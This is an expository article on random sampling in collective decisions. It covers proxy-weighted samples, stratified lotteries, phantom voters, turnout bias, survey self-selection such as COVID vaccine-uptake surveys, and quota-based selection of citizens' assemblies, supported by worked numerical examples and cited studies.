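The average result can be good even when there is a small chance of a very bad one. Suppose one person in 10,000 is at option B and everyone else is at option A. A single random voter chooses B once in 10,000 draws, and the total distance from people to the chosen option is then 9,999 times the minimum. The average of this ratio is about 2, but the average of its square is about 10,000. With three random voters deciding by majority, B wins three times in 100 million draws, and the average square falls to about 4.

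*Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) generalises this example. Sampled voters name their favourite options, and a vote under Copeland's rule then chooses among those favourites. Keeping the average of the ratio's j-th power bounded in every population takes 2j − 1 sampled voters if only they vote, or j if everyone votes on the sample's favourites. With 2j − 1 voters, the chance of a ratio above c is at most (17/c)^j in any metric space.

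The limit is stronger on a line, where a ratio above c is possible only if less than 2/(c + 1) of the population prefers the winner to the best option. With 21 voters, the chance of a ratio above 7 is therefore at most 0.6%, whereas the general formula gives no information until c exceeds 17. With 101 voters, the chance of a ratio above 4 is at most 2%.

Fain and colleagues also ran simulations on 945 ballots from a 2015 vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on how to divide $600,000 among 23 public projects. They measured the distance between two budgets by how much their projects overlapped. Sampling a few voters instead of one produced budgets that were closer to the voters' ballots on average, and far fewer bad outcomes.

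Brustle and colleagues show that, in any metric space, a panel of 51 that weighs distances has at most a 5% chance of choosing an option whose distance from the best one is more than three times the minimum average distance. But a lottery that can draw any panel can't rule out a very bad choice. If enough residents to fill the panel are at one option and everyone else is at another, the lottery could fill every seat from the first group.

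Caragiannis and colleagues reduce this risk with Fair Greedy Capture, a method introduced by Ebadian and Micha. The method grows a circle around every resident at the same speed until one contains n/k people. It gives a randomly chosen member of that group a seat, removes the group, and repeats the process. Choosing 100 people from a town of 10,000 would create groups of 100, so the lone supporter of B could never hold more than one seat. Everyone still has the same chance of a seat.

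For panels of three or more, no possible draw has a ratio above 127. This bound is large, but with an ordinary lottery the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The same is true of panels of two, even on a line. For example, if one person is at 1 and everyone else is at 0, a panel of that person and one other prefers an option at 1 to an option slightly below 0. The known guarantee for the average is weaker than for an ordinary lottery because it requires a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε³.

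In tests, however, Fair Greedy Capture had the better average as well. Caragiannis and colleagues used survey data on 32,561 Americans and 2,498 Austrians, measured distances by traits such as sex and education, and treated each person's position as a possible option. Both methods approached a ratio of 1 as panels grew to 40 members, but the ordinary lottery produced more extreme outliers. In the American data, about 8% of people had identical traits, and the ordinary lottery sometimes chose too few of them. The tests measure how well a panel covers a population's traits, but the members' traits may be a poor guide to their peaks on a particular budget or tax rate.

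## Can a sample do better by weighting its members?

Suppose a lottery draws Chloe, Femi and Grace to set the office thermostat. Their median is Femi's peak, 25 °C, although five of the seven people want a colder room. The other four could correct this without naming a temperature if each told the manager which of the three has the peak closest to their own. Ana, Ben and Dev would choose Chloe (20 °C), and Elif (23 °C) would choose Femi. Chloe would then have four votes, Femi two and Grace one, so the thermostat would be set to 20 °C, one degree from the median of all seven.

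Cohensius and colleagues weight the sample's members through proxy voting, following the economist Gordon Tullock's 1967 proposal to weight representatives by their number of followers. A lottery draws k voters, and everyone else gives their vote to the drawn voter with the nearest peak. The outcome is the weighted median, the drawn peak with at most half of the votes below it and at most half above it.

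### The drawn peak nearest the median wins

Cohensius and colleagues prove that the outcome is always s, the drawn peak closest to the population median m. The proof below ignores ties.

1. Take any drawn peak r below s. Since s is closer to m than r is, the midpoint between r and s lies below m.
2. Everyone with a peak at m or above is therefore closer to s than to r. These people are at least half of the population, and they all give their votes to s or to a drawn voter above s.
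3. By the same argument from the other side, at least half of the votes go to s or to a drawn voter below s. So s is the weighted median.

In effect, the whole population votes on a short list made up of the drawn peaks. The sample median is on that list, so the proxy outcome is never further from m than the sample median.

But as with any short list, the option nearest the median can have up to three times the social cost of another. Suppose 49% of a town want the pool to open at 8:00, 21% at 10:00 and 30% at 11:55. The median is 10:00. If the drawn voters include some who want 8:00 and some who want 11:55, but none who want 10:00, proxy voting picks 11:55 because it is five minutes nearer the median. Opening at 11:55 puts people an average of 46 minutes further from their preferred times than opening at 10:00 does, while opening at 8:00 adds about two minutes. With three drawn voters, the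 expected increase over opening at 10:00 is 18 minutes with proxies and 11 without. With 11 drawn voters, it is three minutes with proxies and five without.

### How much proxies gain

For peaks spread uniformly from 0 to 1, a drawn peak is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 1/2 from the median. The chance that all k drawn peaks are more than z away is (1 − 2z)ᵏ. The average square of the smallest distance, which in this population is also the expected excess cost, is therefore

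1/(2(k + 1)(k + 2)).

When voters are spread evenly along the line, the expected loss from a random sample of k voters without proxies is 1/(4(k + 2)). Proxies divide this loss by (k + 1)/2. Keeping the expected loss to at most 1% of the lowest possible cost therefore takes 13 sampled voters with proxies and 99 without.

| Voters drawn | Uniform population, no proxies | Uniform population, proxies | Worst case, no proxies | Upper limit for any population, proxies |
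|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 1.3% | 13% | 20% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The last column is 2/(k − 1), derived as follows. Let d be the distance from the median to the outcome, and let q be the share of the population less than d from the median. Everyone else is at least d from the median, so the minimum social cost is at least (1 − q)d. At each cut point between the median and the outcome, the majority's margin is at most 2q, so the excess cost is at most 2qd, or 2q/(1 − q) times the minimum. Since q is no larger than the smallest of k uniform draws, this ratio averages at most 2/(k − 1).

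The squared distance between the sample's result and the population median falls like 1/k² with proxies and like 1/k without them, where k is the sample size. Cohensius and colleagues prove the 1/k² rate for symmetric populations and conjecture it for all populations that have people near the median. In their simulations, which used 1,000 random samples for each setting, the error fell at the same rate for asymmetric populations.

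Their method of proof doesn't use symmetry, so it also covers most asymmetric populations. Suppose the density is at least a everywhere within some fixed distance of the median. For z up to that distance, the chance that none of the k drawn peaks is within z of the median is at most (1 − 2az)ᵏ, which is less than e^(−2akz). If the range of peaks is bounded, the average squared distance from the median to the nearest drawn peak is then at most 1/(2a²k²) plus a term that shrinks exponentially in k.

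The rate improves because the nearest of k random people is about 1/k of the population away from the population median, while the sample median is typically about 1/√k away. Proxies also help where few people have peaks near the median. In the town whose density grows with the square of the distance from 21 °C, halving the error takes eight times as many voters with proxies and 64 times as many without.

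Proxies can also improve a group's average. For a uniform population, Cohensius and colleagues show that the squared error of the weighted average also falls like 1/k². Weighting can still make the average worse for a particular draw. If the drawn peaks are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, their plain average equals the population average of 0.5, and weighting moves it to about 0.53.

### One yes-or-no issue, or many

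Weighting helps even more when there is a single yes-or-no issue. With proxies, the larger camp wins as soon as the lottery draws one of its members, because the rest of the camp gives that person their votes. If the smaller camp has a share p of the population, it wins only when it fills every seat, which has probability pᵏ. Meir and colleagues show that the worst-case cost ratio is

1 + (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹/(k·2ᵏ⁻¹).

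Weighting reduces the worst-case loss from 32% to 3.7% with three drawn voters, and from 13% to 0.003% with 11. The gain on a line is smaller because each person chooses a single proxy for all cut points, and at some cut points that proxy is on the other side.

With m unrelated issues, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations of views, so a panel may lack a member who agrees with a given voter on all of them. Meir and colleagues prove that the loss still shrinks exponentially when the issues are independent and equally divisive, but the guarantee applies only when k is well above (2m)ᵐ, which is 216 for three issues and 100,000 for five.

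With many issues, weighting can make outcomes much worse. Suppose a town must decide thousands of unrelated questions. Three quarters of the residents are individualists, and each takes the minority side on a different random 1% of the questions. The other quarter is a bloc whose members all have identical views and take the minority side on 0.9% of the questions. Two individualists disagree on 1.98% of the questions, but an individualist and a bloc member disagree on only 1.88%. So if the panel includes anyone from the bloc, every individualist who isn't on it chooses a bloc member as their proxy, and the bloc decides everything. People then disagree with the outcome on 1.4% of the questions on average, compared with just under 1% if the majority decided each question.

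Meir and colleagues use this construction to prove that the worst-case ratio is at least 9/8 for weighted panels of any size. As both minority shares become small and nearly equal, the ratio in the example approaches 3/2 − ½·(3/4)ᵏ for a panel of k voters. This is 9/8 for one voter and rises towards 3/2 as k grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone from the bloc. An unweighted panel of 101 would hardly ever side with the bloc against the majority, since at most about 26% of the town agrees with the bloc on those questions.

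Meir and colleagues prove that when the number of issues is unlimited, an unweighted random panel has the lowest worst-case ratio among a broad family of rules. These rules choose and weight the panel based only on how much people disagree with one another, and the panel then votes on each issue separately.

Proxy voting may work better on real opinions than in this worst case. Cohensius and colleagues tested it on approval ballots from the 2002 French presidential election, people's rankings of sushi and students' rankings of courses, treating each candidate or pair of options as a separate issue. Weighting reduced the error in every dataset, except for very small samples of the French ballots. The members who agreed most with the majority attracted the most votes, but no single member dominated.

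### What proxy voting costs

With a small sample, most people don't have to take part, but with proxy voting everyone has to compare themselves with the drawn voters. If they could report their own peaks just as easily, the group could take the median of those. Proxies are useful when choosing a representative is easier than choosing a number. In *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, Bielous and Meir (2023) suggest that a follower may know which proxy is closest without knowing their own exact position.

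A second random sample can choose proxies nearly as well as the whole population. If 11 people study the question and 1,000 others, drawn at random, each choose one of them as a proxy, the outcome is whichever of the 11 peaks is nearest the median peak of the 1,000. In a uniform population, this loses about 1.4%, compared with 1.3% if the whole population chooses proxies. But if the 1,000 can name their own peaks, the median of those peaks loses only 0.1%.

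Weighting can also reward misreporting, though Bielous and Meir prove that, with symmetric preferences, a follower can't gain by choosing a proxy other than the nearest. For example, if a follower's peak is above the median, switching proxies can only leave the outcome unchanged or move it to a lower drawn peak, which is further from the follower's own.

But a drawn voter can gain by misreporting their peak. Suppose the population median is 0.5 and the drawn peaks are 0.4 and 0.7. With honest reports, 0.4 wins because it is nearer to the median. If the voter at 0.7 reports 0.59, that report is nearer and wins, so the outcome is 0.11 from their peak instead of 0.3. Bielous and Meir prove that some drawn voter can gain this way exactly when there are drawn peaks on both sides of the median and none on it. In a large population with 11 drawn voters, 99.9% of draws meet this condition.

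In a large population, where one report can't shift the median, the first such lie always brings the outcome closer to the median. The voter at 0.4 could then report 0.42, and the two might continue until their reports meet near 0.5. Bielous and Meir prove that the outcome reaches the median if nobody reports a position across the median from their own peak and the steps don't shrink too quickly. If positions are whole numbers, the steps can't shrink too quickly, so the first condition is enough.

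The lies do more harm in small groups, where a false report on the other side of the median can move the median itself. In one example with nine people, a series of lies moves the outcome from 11 units below the median to 5 above it, yet the total distance rises from 84 to 86. The lies also matter if the proxies will later decide other questions, because followers who chose a proxy based on a false position may have chosen the wrong person.

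Bielous and Meir show that a drawn voter who knows nothing about the followers' peaks can't lie about their own position without risking a worse outcome for themselves. A published poll would supply that information, so organisers who use proxies should avoid releasing one before the drawn voters commit to their positions.

### Drawing the sample in strata

Organisers can also use known features of the population, such as age or district, when they draw the sample. In stratified sampling, they divide people into groups (strata) by such a feature and draw from each stratum in proportion to its size, so everyone still has the same chance of selection.

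The benefit depends on how much the strata differ at each cut point. Suppose a share p of the population has peaks above a cut point t, and the share in stratum i is pᵢ. Let wᵢ be that stratum's share of the population. With independent draws, the number of sampled voters with peaks above t has variance

k·[p(1 − p) − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²].

The first term is the variance without strata, and the sum is the reduction from stratifying. At the median, p is 1/2. If homeowners and renters each make up half of a town, and 80% of homeowners but only 20% of renters have peaks above the median, the variance falls by 36%. A stratified sample of 101 is then about as accurate as an ordinary sample of 158. If the shares are 60% and 40% instead, the variance falls by only 4%, which is equivalent to adding about four voters.

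In the ideal case, the organisers know the order of everyone's peaks, divide the population into k equal groups from lowest to highest, and draw one person from each. The sample median then always comes from the middle group. In a uniform population with 11 voters, the loss is 0.3%, even lower than with proxies. But grouping people by the peaks they report would reward lying, as in the office's balanced panel, so organisers need to group them by features they can't easily misstate.

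Irrelevant strata do almost no harm. At worst, they lose the small advantage an ordinary lottery gets from never drawing the same person twice. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that if every stratum has the same share, the variance rises by a factor of at least (N − 1)/(N − m) for N people in m strata. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, prove that with k seats and n people, the factor is at most (n − 1)/(n − k), provided each stratum is large enough for one seat. For Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, that limit is about 1.00003.

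Benadè and colleagues also tested strata on two years of a large American social survey, with panels of 50. They formed strata from 14 features, such as age, education and religion, taken in random order, and measured how well the panels represented groups defined by other survey answers. On average, stratifying improved representation as much as adding 1.5 seats in the 2014 data and 4 in the 2016 data, where a few very good stratifications raised the average. Strata that one of the researchers designed by hand clearly outperformed a simple division by gender and race. The Irish assembly cost roughly €10,000 per member, so a gain equal to even a few extra seats is worthwhile.

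Stratifying by more features soon becomes impractical. Plain stratified sampling works only for a single feature with exact quotas (*Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026). Organisers can combine several features into one, but the number of quotas grows exponentially with the number of features (*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, 2024). Six features with four values each give 4,096 combinations, far too many for a panel of 100.

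### Using a forecast of the median

An earlier vote or a poll may give the organisers a forecast of the population median. They can add phantom voters at the forecast to the sample, which keeps the rule strategyproof as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the reports. Suppose they add ten phantoms to 101 drawn voters. If the forecast lies between the 46th and 56th lowest reported peaks, it is the median of all 111 numbers. Otherwise, the median is whichever of those two peaks is nearer the forecast.

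In an ordinary population, the outcome then equals a perfect forecast in about 68% of draws, and the expected excess cost falls by about 85%. If the forecast is far off, the outcome is always the 46th or the 56th peak, and the expected excess cost roughly doubles. For a uniform town, the expected excess cost is about 0.15% with a perfect forecast, 1% with none and 2% with a terrible one. The forecast helps on average if it is within about six percentile points of the true median. More phantoms would increase both the possible gain and the possible damage.

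A rule's consistency is its guarantee when the forecast is correct, and its robustness is its guarantee when the forecast is wrong. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between them when everyone votes but the social cost leaves out the z people furthest from the outcome. The median is then not always best. If z is less than a third of the population, the paper's rule picks the best point whenever the forecast is correct, and no strategyproof rule that does so has better robustness. With 100 people and 11 left out, a wrong forecast can raise the social cost to at most 1.62 times the minimum.

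A forecast can also help when everyone votes and there are two dimensions. Taking the median separately on each axis can give a social cost up to √2 times the minimum. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) proposes a rule that does at least as well when the forecast is correct. On a line, the median already has the lowest social cost when everyone votes, so a forecast of it is useful only when some votes are missing.

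## What if the people who vote are not a random sample?

Weights, strata and forecasts can improve a sample drawn by lottery. In most votes, though, people choose whether to take part, and those who do may want something different from those who don't. Having more voters reduces chance error but not selection bias, which is the error that comes from who votes.

Suppose turnout is 60% among people below a town's median and 40% among those above it. Out of every 100 residents, 30 from the lower half and 20 from the upper half vote. The midpoint of these 50 voters has 25 voters below it. At 60% turnout, those 25 voters correspond to about 42 residents. The outcome settles near the 42nd percentile of residents, however large the town is.

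If a share a of the lower half of the electorate and a smaller share b of the upper half vote, the outcome is at the percentile ¼(1 + b/a), on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the ratio of the two shares matters. Turnouts of 3% and 2% give the 42nd percentile, as do 60% and 40%, while 90% and 85% give the 49th.

In a uniform population, the outcome's social cost exceeds the minimum by a fraction (1 − b/a)²/4, or 1/36 (2.8%) here. With a random sample of k voters, the average excess is 1/(k + 2), so about 34 random voters do as well as any number of self-selected ones. The table gives the expected extra cost when voters are drawn at random from the people willing to vote.

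| Votes counted | Everyone equally willing | 60% of the lower half and 40% of the upper half willing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.8% |

Biased turnout raises the social cost more in a divided town. Suppose 45% of residents want the pool to open at 8 and 55% want noon, and 60% of the first group vote but only 40% of the second. Out of every 100 residents, 27 vote for 8 o'clock and 22 for noon, so 8 o'clock wins, with a social cost 22% above the minimum. A random sample of 101 residents would choose 8 o'clock in 16% of draws, while a self-selected electorate of a million with these turnout rates would choose it every time.

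These figures assume that both sides care equally. Unequal turnout can also help if the side that cares more votes at a higher rate. In the bar with 51 regulars and 50 neighbours, each neighbour would pay ten times as much as a regular to move closing time by an hour. If 60% of the neighbours and 40% of the regulars vote, 10 o'clock beats midnight by 30 votes to about 20. That is the better outcome because the neighbours would together pay far more for their preferred closing time.

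### Staying home when one vote changes nothing

Cohensius and colleagues also ask which of the drawn voters would choose to vote. They assume that these voters know one another's peaks and stay home if their vote would not change the result. When the number of voters is even, the rule takes the lower of the two middle peaks. Under the plain median, only the person with the lowest peak ends up voting.

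In the office, it could happen like this.

1. All seven people vote, and the outcome is Dev's peak, 21 °C. If Ana leaves, the two middle peaks are 21 and 23, and the lower one is still 21. So Ana stays home.
2. With six voters, anyone above the outcome can leave without changing it. Grace goes, and 21 is the middle of the remaining five.
3. People keep leaving in turn from below and above until Dev votes alone.
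4. Now Ana can gain by coming back. With two voters the lower peak wins, so the outcome falls to 18. Dev's vote no longer changes anything, and he leaves too.

Ana now sets the thermostat by herself. If one other person joined her, the result would be the lower of their two peaks, which is still Ana's, so nobody gains by being the only one to join her. Any two of the others could outvote her together.

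The general proof has the same steps. If three or more people vote and their number is odd, anyone below the median can stay home without changing the outcome. If the number is even, anyone above the outcome can. So no group of two or more voters is stable, and a lone voter is stable only if nobody has a lower peak. The outcome gets worse as the lottery draws more people, because the lowest of many peaks is more extreme than the lowest of a few. In a uniform population, the expected total distance between people's peaks and the outcome is 33% above the minimum when the lottery draws one person, 72% when it draws 11, and 96% when it draws 101.

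This collapse depends on the tie rule. If the higher middle peak won, Grace would be the last voter instead of Ana. If a coin toss decides between the two middle peaks, everyone has a reason to vote. When the number of voters is even and someone above the middle pair leaves, the lower peak wins for certain instead of half the time. When the number is odd and someone below the median leaves, the median peak no longer wins for certain but faces a coin toss against a higher one. Taking the midpoint of the two middle peaks also gives everyone a reason to vote, but unlike the coin toss, it rewards misreporting.

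With proxy voting, where everyone else gives their vote to the nearest active voter, the active peak nearest the population median always wins. The drawn voter nearest the median therefore gains by voting, because the outcome then becomes their own peak. Once this person votes, the others can abstain without changing the outcome. In the end only one person votes, but the outcome is the same as if every drawn voter had. This argument doesn't depend on how the rule breaks ties between middle peaks.

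If the group takes the average of the votes without proxies, nearly everyone has a reason to vote, because each vote moves the result a little. Nearly everyone also has a reason to vote when a panel decides many unrelated yes-or-no questions by majority, because each member is probably decisive on at least one of them.

### Meetings that cost time to attend

Voting usually takes time or effort, so a person may stay home even when their vote would change the result slightly. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) studies a meeting that adopts a compromise, such as the median, among the favourite policies of those who attend. With an even number of attendees, the median is the midpoint between the two middle favourites. Each person attends if that improves the outcome for them by enough to outweigh the time and effort of going.

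Suppose the peaks of a library's users are evenly spaced between 30 and 50 opening hours a week. Each user's harm is the square of the distance between the outcome and their peak, and attending adds 9 units of harm, as much as an outcome three hours from their peak. In one equilibrium, users with peaks of 37 or less or 43 or more attend, the rest stay home, and the outcome is 40.

- If a user who wants 43 hours stayed away, the outcome would fall to 37, and their harm would rise from 9 to 36. Attending is worth the 9 units.
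- If a user who wants 42 hours came, the outcome would rise to 42. That would remove only 4 units of harm, so they stay home.
- A user who wants 50 hours would see the outcome fall from 40 to 37 by leaving, and their harm would rise from 100 to 169.

The moderates stay away because they already have nearly what they want. Their absence doesn't bias the outcome, but it leaves a gap in the middle of the attendees' positions. If one fewer person votes, the outcome jumps to 37 or 43.

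Osborne and colleagues then suppose that each person who plans to attend has a small chance of being unable to come. One more attendee at a large meeting would now rarely change the outcome much, so fewer people find the trip worthwhile. As the population grows, the number who plan to attend stays below a fixed limit, and those who do have the most extreme peaks. Unless equal numbers from each side arrive, the outcome is close to one end of the line. For the library, this is about 30 or 50 hours, and the social cost is twice the lowest possible if the users' peaks are uniform.

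The article originally claimed that, under its assumptions, the number of attendees is always even. Francesco De Sinopoli and Giovanna Iannantuoni found a counterexample, and Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) corrected the result in *Meetings with Costly Participation*. Equilibria with an odd number of attendees also exist, and in these the outcome is exactly one attendee's peak. These equilibria still have a stretch of moderate positions with no attendees, but it lies on one side of the outcome. The original claim is correct when peaks are evenly spaced, as in the library example.

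Some public hearings fit this account. Osborne and colleagues describe two successive hearings on Rhode Island's fisheries. Either sport fishers or commercial fishers far outnumbered the other group at the first, and the imbalance reversed at the second. The state's policy favoured conservation after the first hearing and fishing after the second. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with costly participation*, tested the theory on data from the clam fishery off the US mid-Atlantic coast. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to attend the meetings that set the rules. Larger, closer and more influential firms also attended more often. The simple model leaves this out because it gives everyone the same cost of attending and the same weight. In an earlier draft, Turner and Weninger (2001) reported that the attendees' opinions did not represent those of all the regulated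 firms.

### Abstaining when the choice is between two options

With a short list of options, abstention can improve the result. Majority voting between two options can pick one with almost three times the social cost of the other, because people who barely prefer the winner count as much as people who strongly oppose it. Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2018), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, let the people who barely care stay home. If a voter is at distance d from the nearer option and D from the other, they vote with probability

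((D − d)/(D + d))^β,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0 everyone votes, and with β = 1 the formula matches an earlier model by the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner.

The town in the earlier example must give its whole fund either to the library (0) or to the playground (1). The 51% who want the playground to get 0.49 of the fund are almost indifferent, so with β = 1 only one in fifty of them votes. The 49% who want it to get the whole fund all vote, so the playground wins, which is the better outcome.

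People who dislike both options also stay home, which creates a different bad case. Suppose a pool can open at 8:00 or 9:00, and 30% of the town's residents want 8:00 while 70% want 9:42. The second group is 42 minutes from one option and 102 minutes from the other, so each member votes with probability 60/144, or about 42%. Out of every 100 residents, 30 vote for 8:00 and about 29 for 9:00, so 8:00 is the expected winner although its social cost is 1.51 times that of 9:00. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that the expected winner's ratio never exceeds about 1.52 when β = 1. The worst-case ratio is lowest, about 1.41, when β is about 0.7. The guarantee holds only if turnout depends on distance as the formula assumes. Their literature review mentions other influences on turnout, such as education, income and a sense of civic duty, which may have little to do with how much a person has at stake.

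### What surveys show about self-selection

Elections rarely show what non-voters wanted. Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination are a better test, because official records include vaccinated people who never answer surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with these records in the first months of 2021. The largest, which Facebook ran with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, had about 250,000 responses a week. By late May it estimated that 70% of adults had received a first dose, against an official figure of 53%, according to Harvard (2021). A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A poll of about 1,000 people, from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, was about 4 points off.

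Bradley and colleagues break the error of any survey into three factors:

error = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ.

Here N is the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey includes it. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, so the size of the population cancels out. When willingness to respond depends on the answer, ρ does not shrink as the population grows, and the error depends on the share of the population that responds. For the Facebook survey in May, the error of 17 points implies a correlation of only about 0.01, yet the survey's 250,000 responses were no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

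The formula also applies to the yes-or-no vote at each cut point. If self-selection overstated the share who want more by 17 percentage points at every cut point near the median, the outcome would be at the 67th percentile. In a uniform population, the average distance between people's preferred points and that outcome would be 12% above the minimum, which is about the increase expected when seven random voters decide.

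Other countries had the same problem. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that a weekly survey in India, with a median of 25,000 responses, was only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. Of the 34 German surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and the median error was 9.8 points. Most were too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low. Because the direction of the error can change, organisers can't safely measure the bias once and subtract it from later results.

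Weighting the responses by known traits helped only a little. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the small Ipsos poll using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted poll was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the difference came from how the surveys recruited people. Being small doesn't make a survey accurate, though, since two of three other small and medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

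### Lotteries among volunteers

Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy and make recommendations, try to limit self-selection by inviting people at random. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. The organisers send out thousands of invitations, and typically 2% to 5% of these lead someone to volunteer. They then set quotas for traits such as gender, age and education (for example, 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40) and draw a panel of volunteers that meets every quota. According to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), the quotas usually include some measure of political opinion.

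Even the invitations to a citizens' assembly may not go to a simple random sample. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that in Germany, where organisers send invitations through municipalities, many municipalities are reluctant to let them sample more than about 10% of residents. Some municipalities also have very few residents to sample, and the smallest has nine.

Organisers must give volunteers unequal chances of a seat to meet the quotas, because some groups volunteer more than others. If graduates are overrepresented in the pool, each graduate needs a lower chance than each non-graduate. Flanigan and colleagues found that the Sortition Foundation's earlier algorithm made the chances far more unequal than necessary. In one pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. They designed a replacement,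 LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. For the same pool, it gave every volunteer a chance of at least 2.6%.

Flanigan and colleagues show that the people the old algorithm neglected can't have been so much keener to volunteer that their overall chances evened out. In a typical pool, the least favoured volunteer's chance of being chosen was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, such people would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as others, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2% or more.

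By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used the selection method LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels, and Caragiannis and colleagues note that organisers also used it for Germany's assembly on nutrition. LEXIMIN chooses from only a few possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend closely on another's. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, as if the organisers drew panels at random until one qualified. A fast version of this worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. When the researchers left out one category of quotas, such as age, panels from the new method were more likely to meet the omitted quotas by chance.

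People selected for a panel can also drop out before it decides anything. *Alternates, Assemble!* found that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies, so a panel that met every quota when it was selected may not meet them all at the first session.

### What quotas cannot correct

A quota removes selection bias completely if the volunteers in each group are typical of that group. Suppose homeowners and renters each make up half of a town, and 80% of homeowners but only 20% of renters have peaks above the median. If 3% of renters and 2% of homeowners volunteer, and peaks don't affect who volunteers within each group, only 44% of the volunteers have peaks above the median. Giving each group half the seats brings that share back to 50%.

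Now suppose volunteering depends on people's peaks, with 3% of those below the median volunteering and 2% of those above it, among homeowners and renters alike. Then 40% of the pool has peaks above the median. Giving homeowners and renters half the seats each raises this share to 43.5%, because the volunteers in each group still lean towards the lower side. The outcome moves from about the 42nd percentile to the 44th. In a uniform population, the loss falls from 2.8% to 1.3%, and adding more seats would not reduce it further.

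Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether quotas on some traits also balance a panel on others. They treated 1,151 people from a British survey as the pool and used LEXIMIN to draw panels from it. Panels with quotas for demographic traits matched the pool's range of concern about climate change no better than purely random panels did. Adding a quota for party hardly helped, and only a quota for climate concern itself made a substantial difference. When the respondents chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better, party and climate concern mattered more than any demographic trait.

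But a quota for opinions on the question at hand is hard to set, because the organisers need to know how common each opinion is in the whole population, and a survey of volunteers can be wrong by ten points or more. Volunteers can also gain by misreporting their opinions when asked directly, as in the office panel that grouped people by the temperature they asked for.

Organisers can also reduce the bias by persuading more of the reluctant people to accept. Ancient Athens did something like this when it began paying citizens about a day's wage for attending the assembly. Inviting twice as many people does not reduce the bias if 3% of the lower half and 2% of the upper half still accept. Raising the upper half's rate from 2% to 2.5% cuts the loss in a uniform population from 2.8% to 0.7%.

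## How well do real preferences and real votes fit the theorem?

The median voter theorem assumes that everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. Complete rankings from real voters almost never meet that condition exactly. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a public library of voting data, contains no set of complete rankings that is single-peaked on any order of the options. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) reports the same result for 25 PrefLib files, 20 of which contain rankings of figure skaters.

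The test is strict, since one odd ballot among thousands is enough to fail it. PrefLib is also a poor guide to votes on budgets or closing times. As *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) notes, many of its files rank political candidates, films or types of sushi, which have no obvious order. It is more informative to measure how far a set of rankings is from being single-peaked, and there are several ways to do so:

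- Count the voters whose rankings fit the best available order of the options.
- Count the options that must go before everyone's ranking fits. Elkind and colleagues give the example of voters who reject a 20% tax rate on principle because it is the status quo. Removing that one rate could leave single-peaked preferences over the others.
- Let each voter ignore a few options of their own choosing. On this measure, two sets of Irish ballots come close to being single-peaked in two dimensions. That condition is much looser, because any rankings of up to four options satisfy it.
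- Count how many times neighbouring options in the voters' rankings must swap places.

*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) applies the last measure to 3,102 real sets of rankings from PrefLib. It compares how close each set is to being single-peaked and to being group-separable, a different pattern in which the options can be repeatedly split into two blocks, with each voter ranking all of one block above all of the other. Rankings from charts were mostly nearer to single-peaked, those from sport were mostly nearer to group-separable, and those from experiments split about evenly. These results don't give a general rate, because a set of rankings may be far from even the nearer pattern, and one dataset supplies most of the total.

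In their simulations, they placed 96 voters and eight options at random in a space where everyone prefers nearer options. On a line, the resulting rankings are already single-peaked. In a plane, making them single-peaked takes an average of 2.8 swaps per voter, and in five dimensions it takes 4.3. Completely random rankings need 7.0.

### Deliberation brings preferences closer to a line

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. They used nine deliberative polls, in which organisers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and interview them again. The polls covered thirteen issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue they were asked about.

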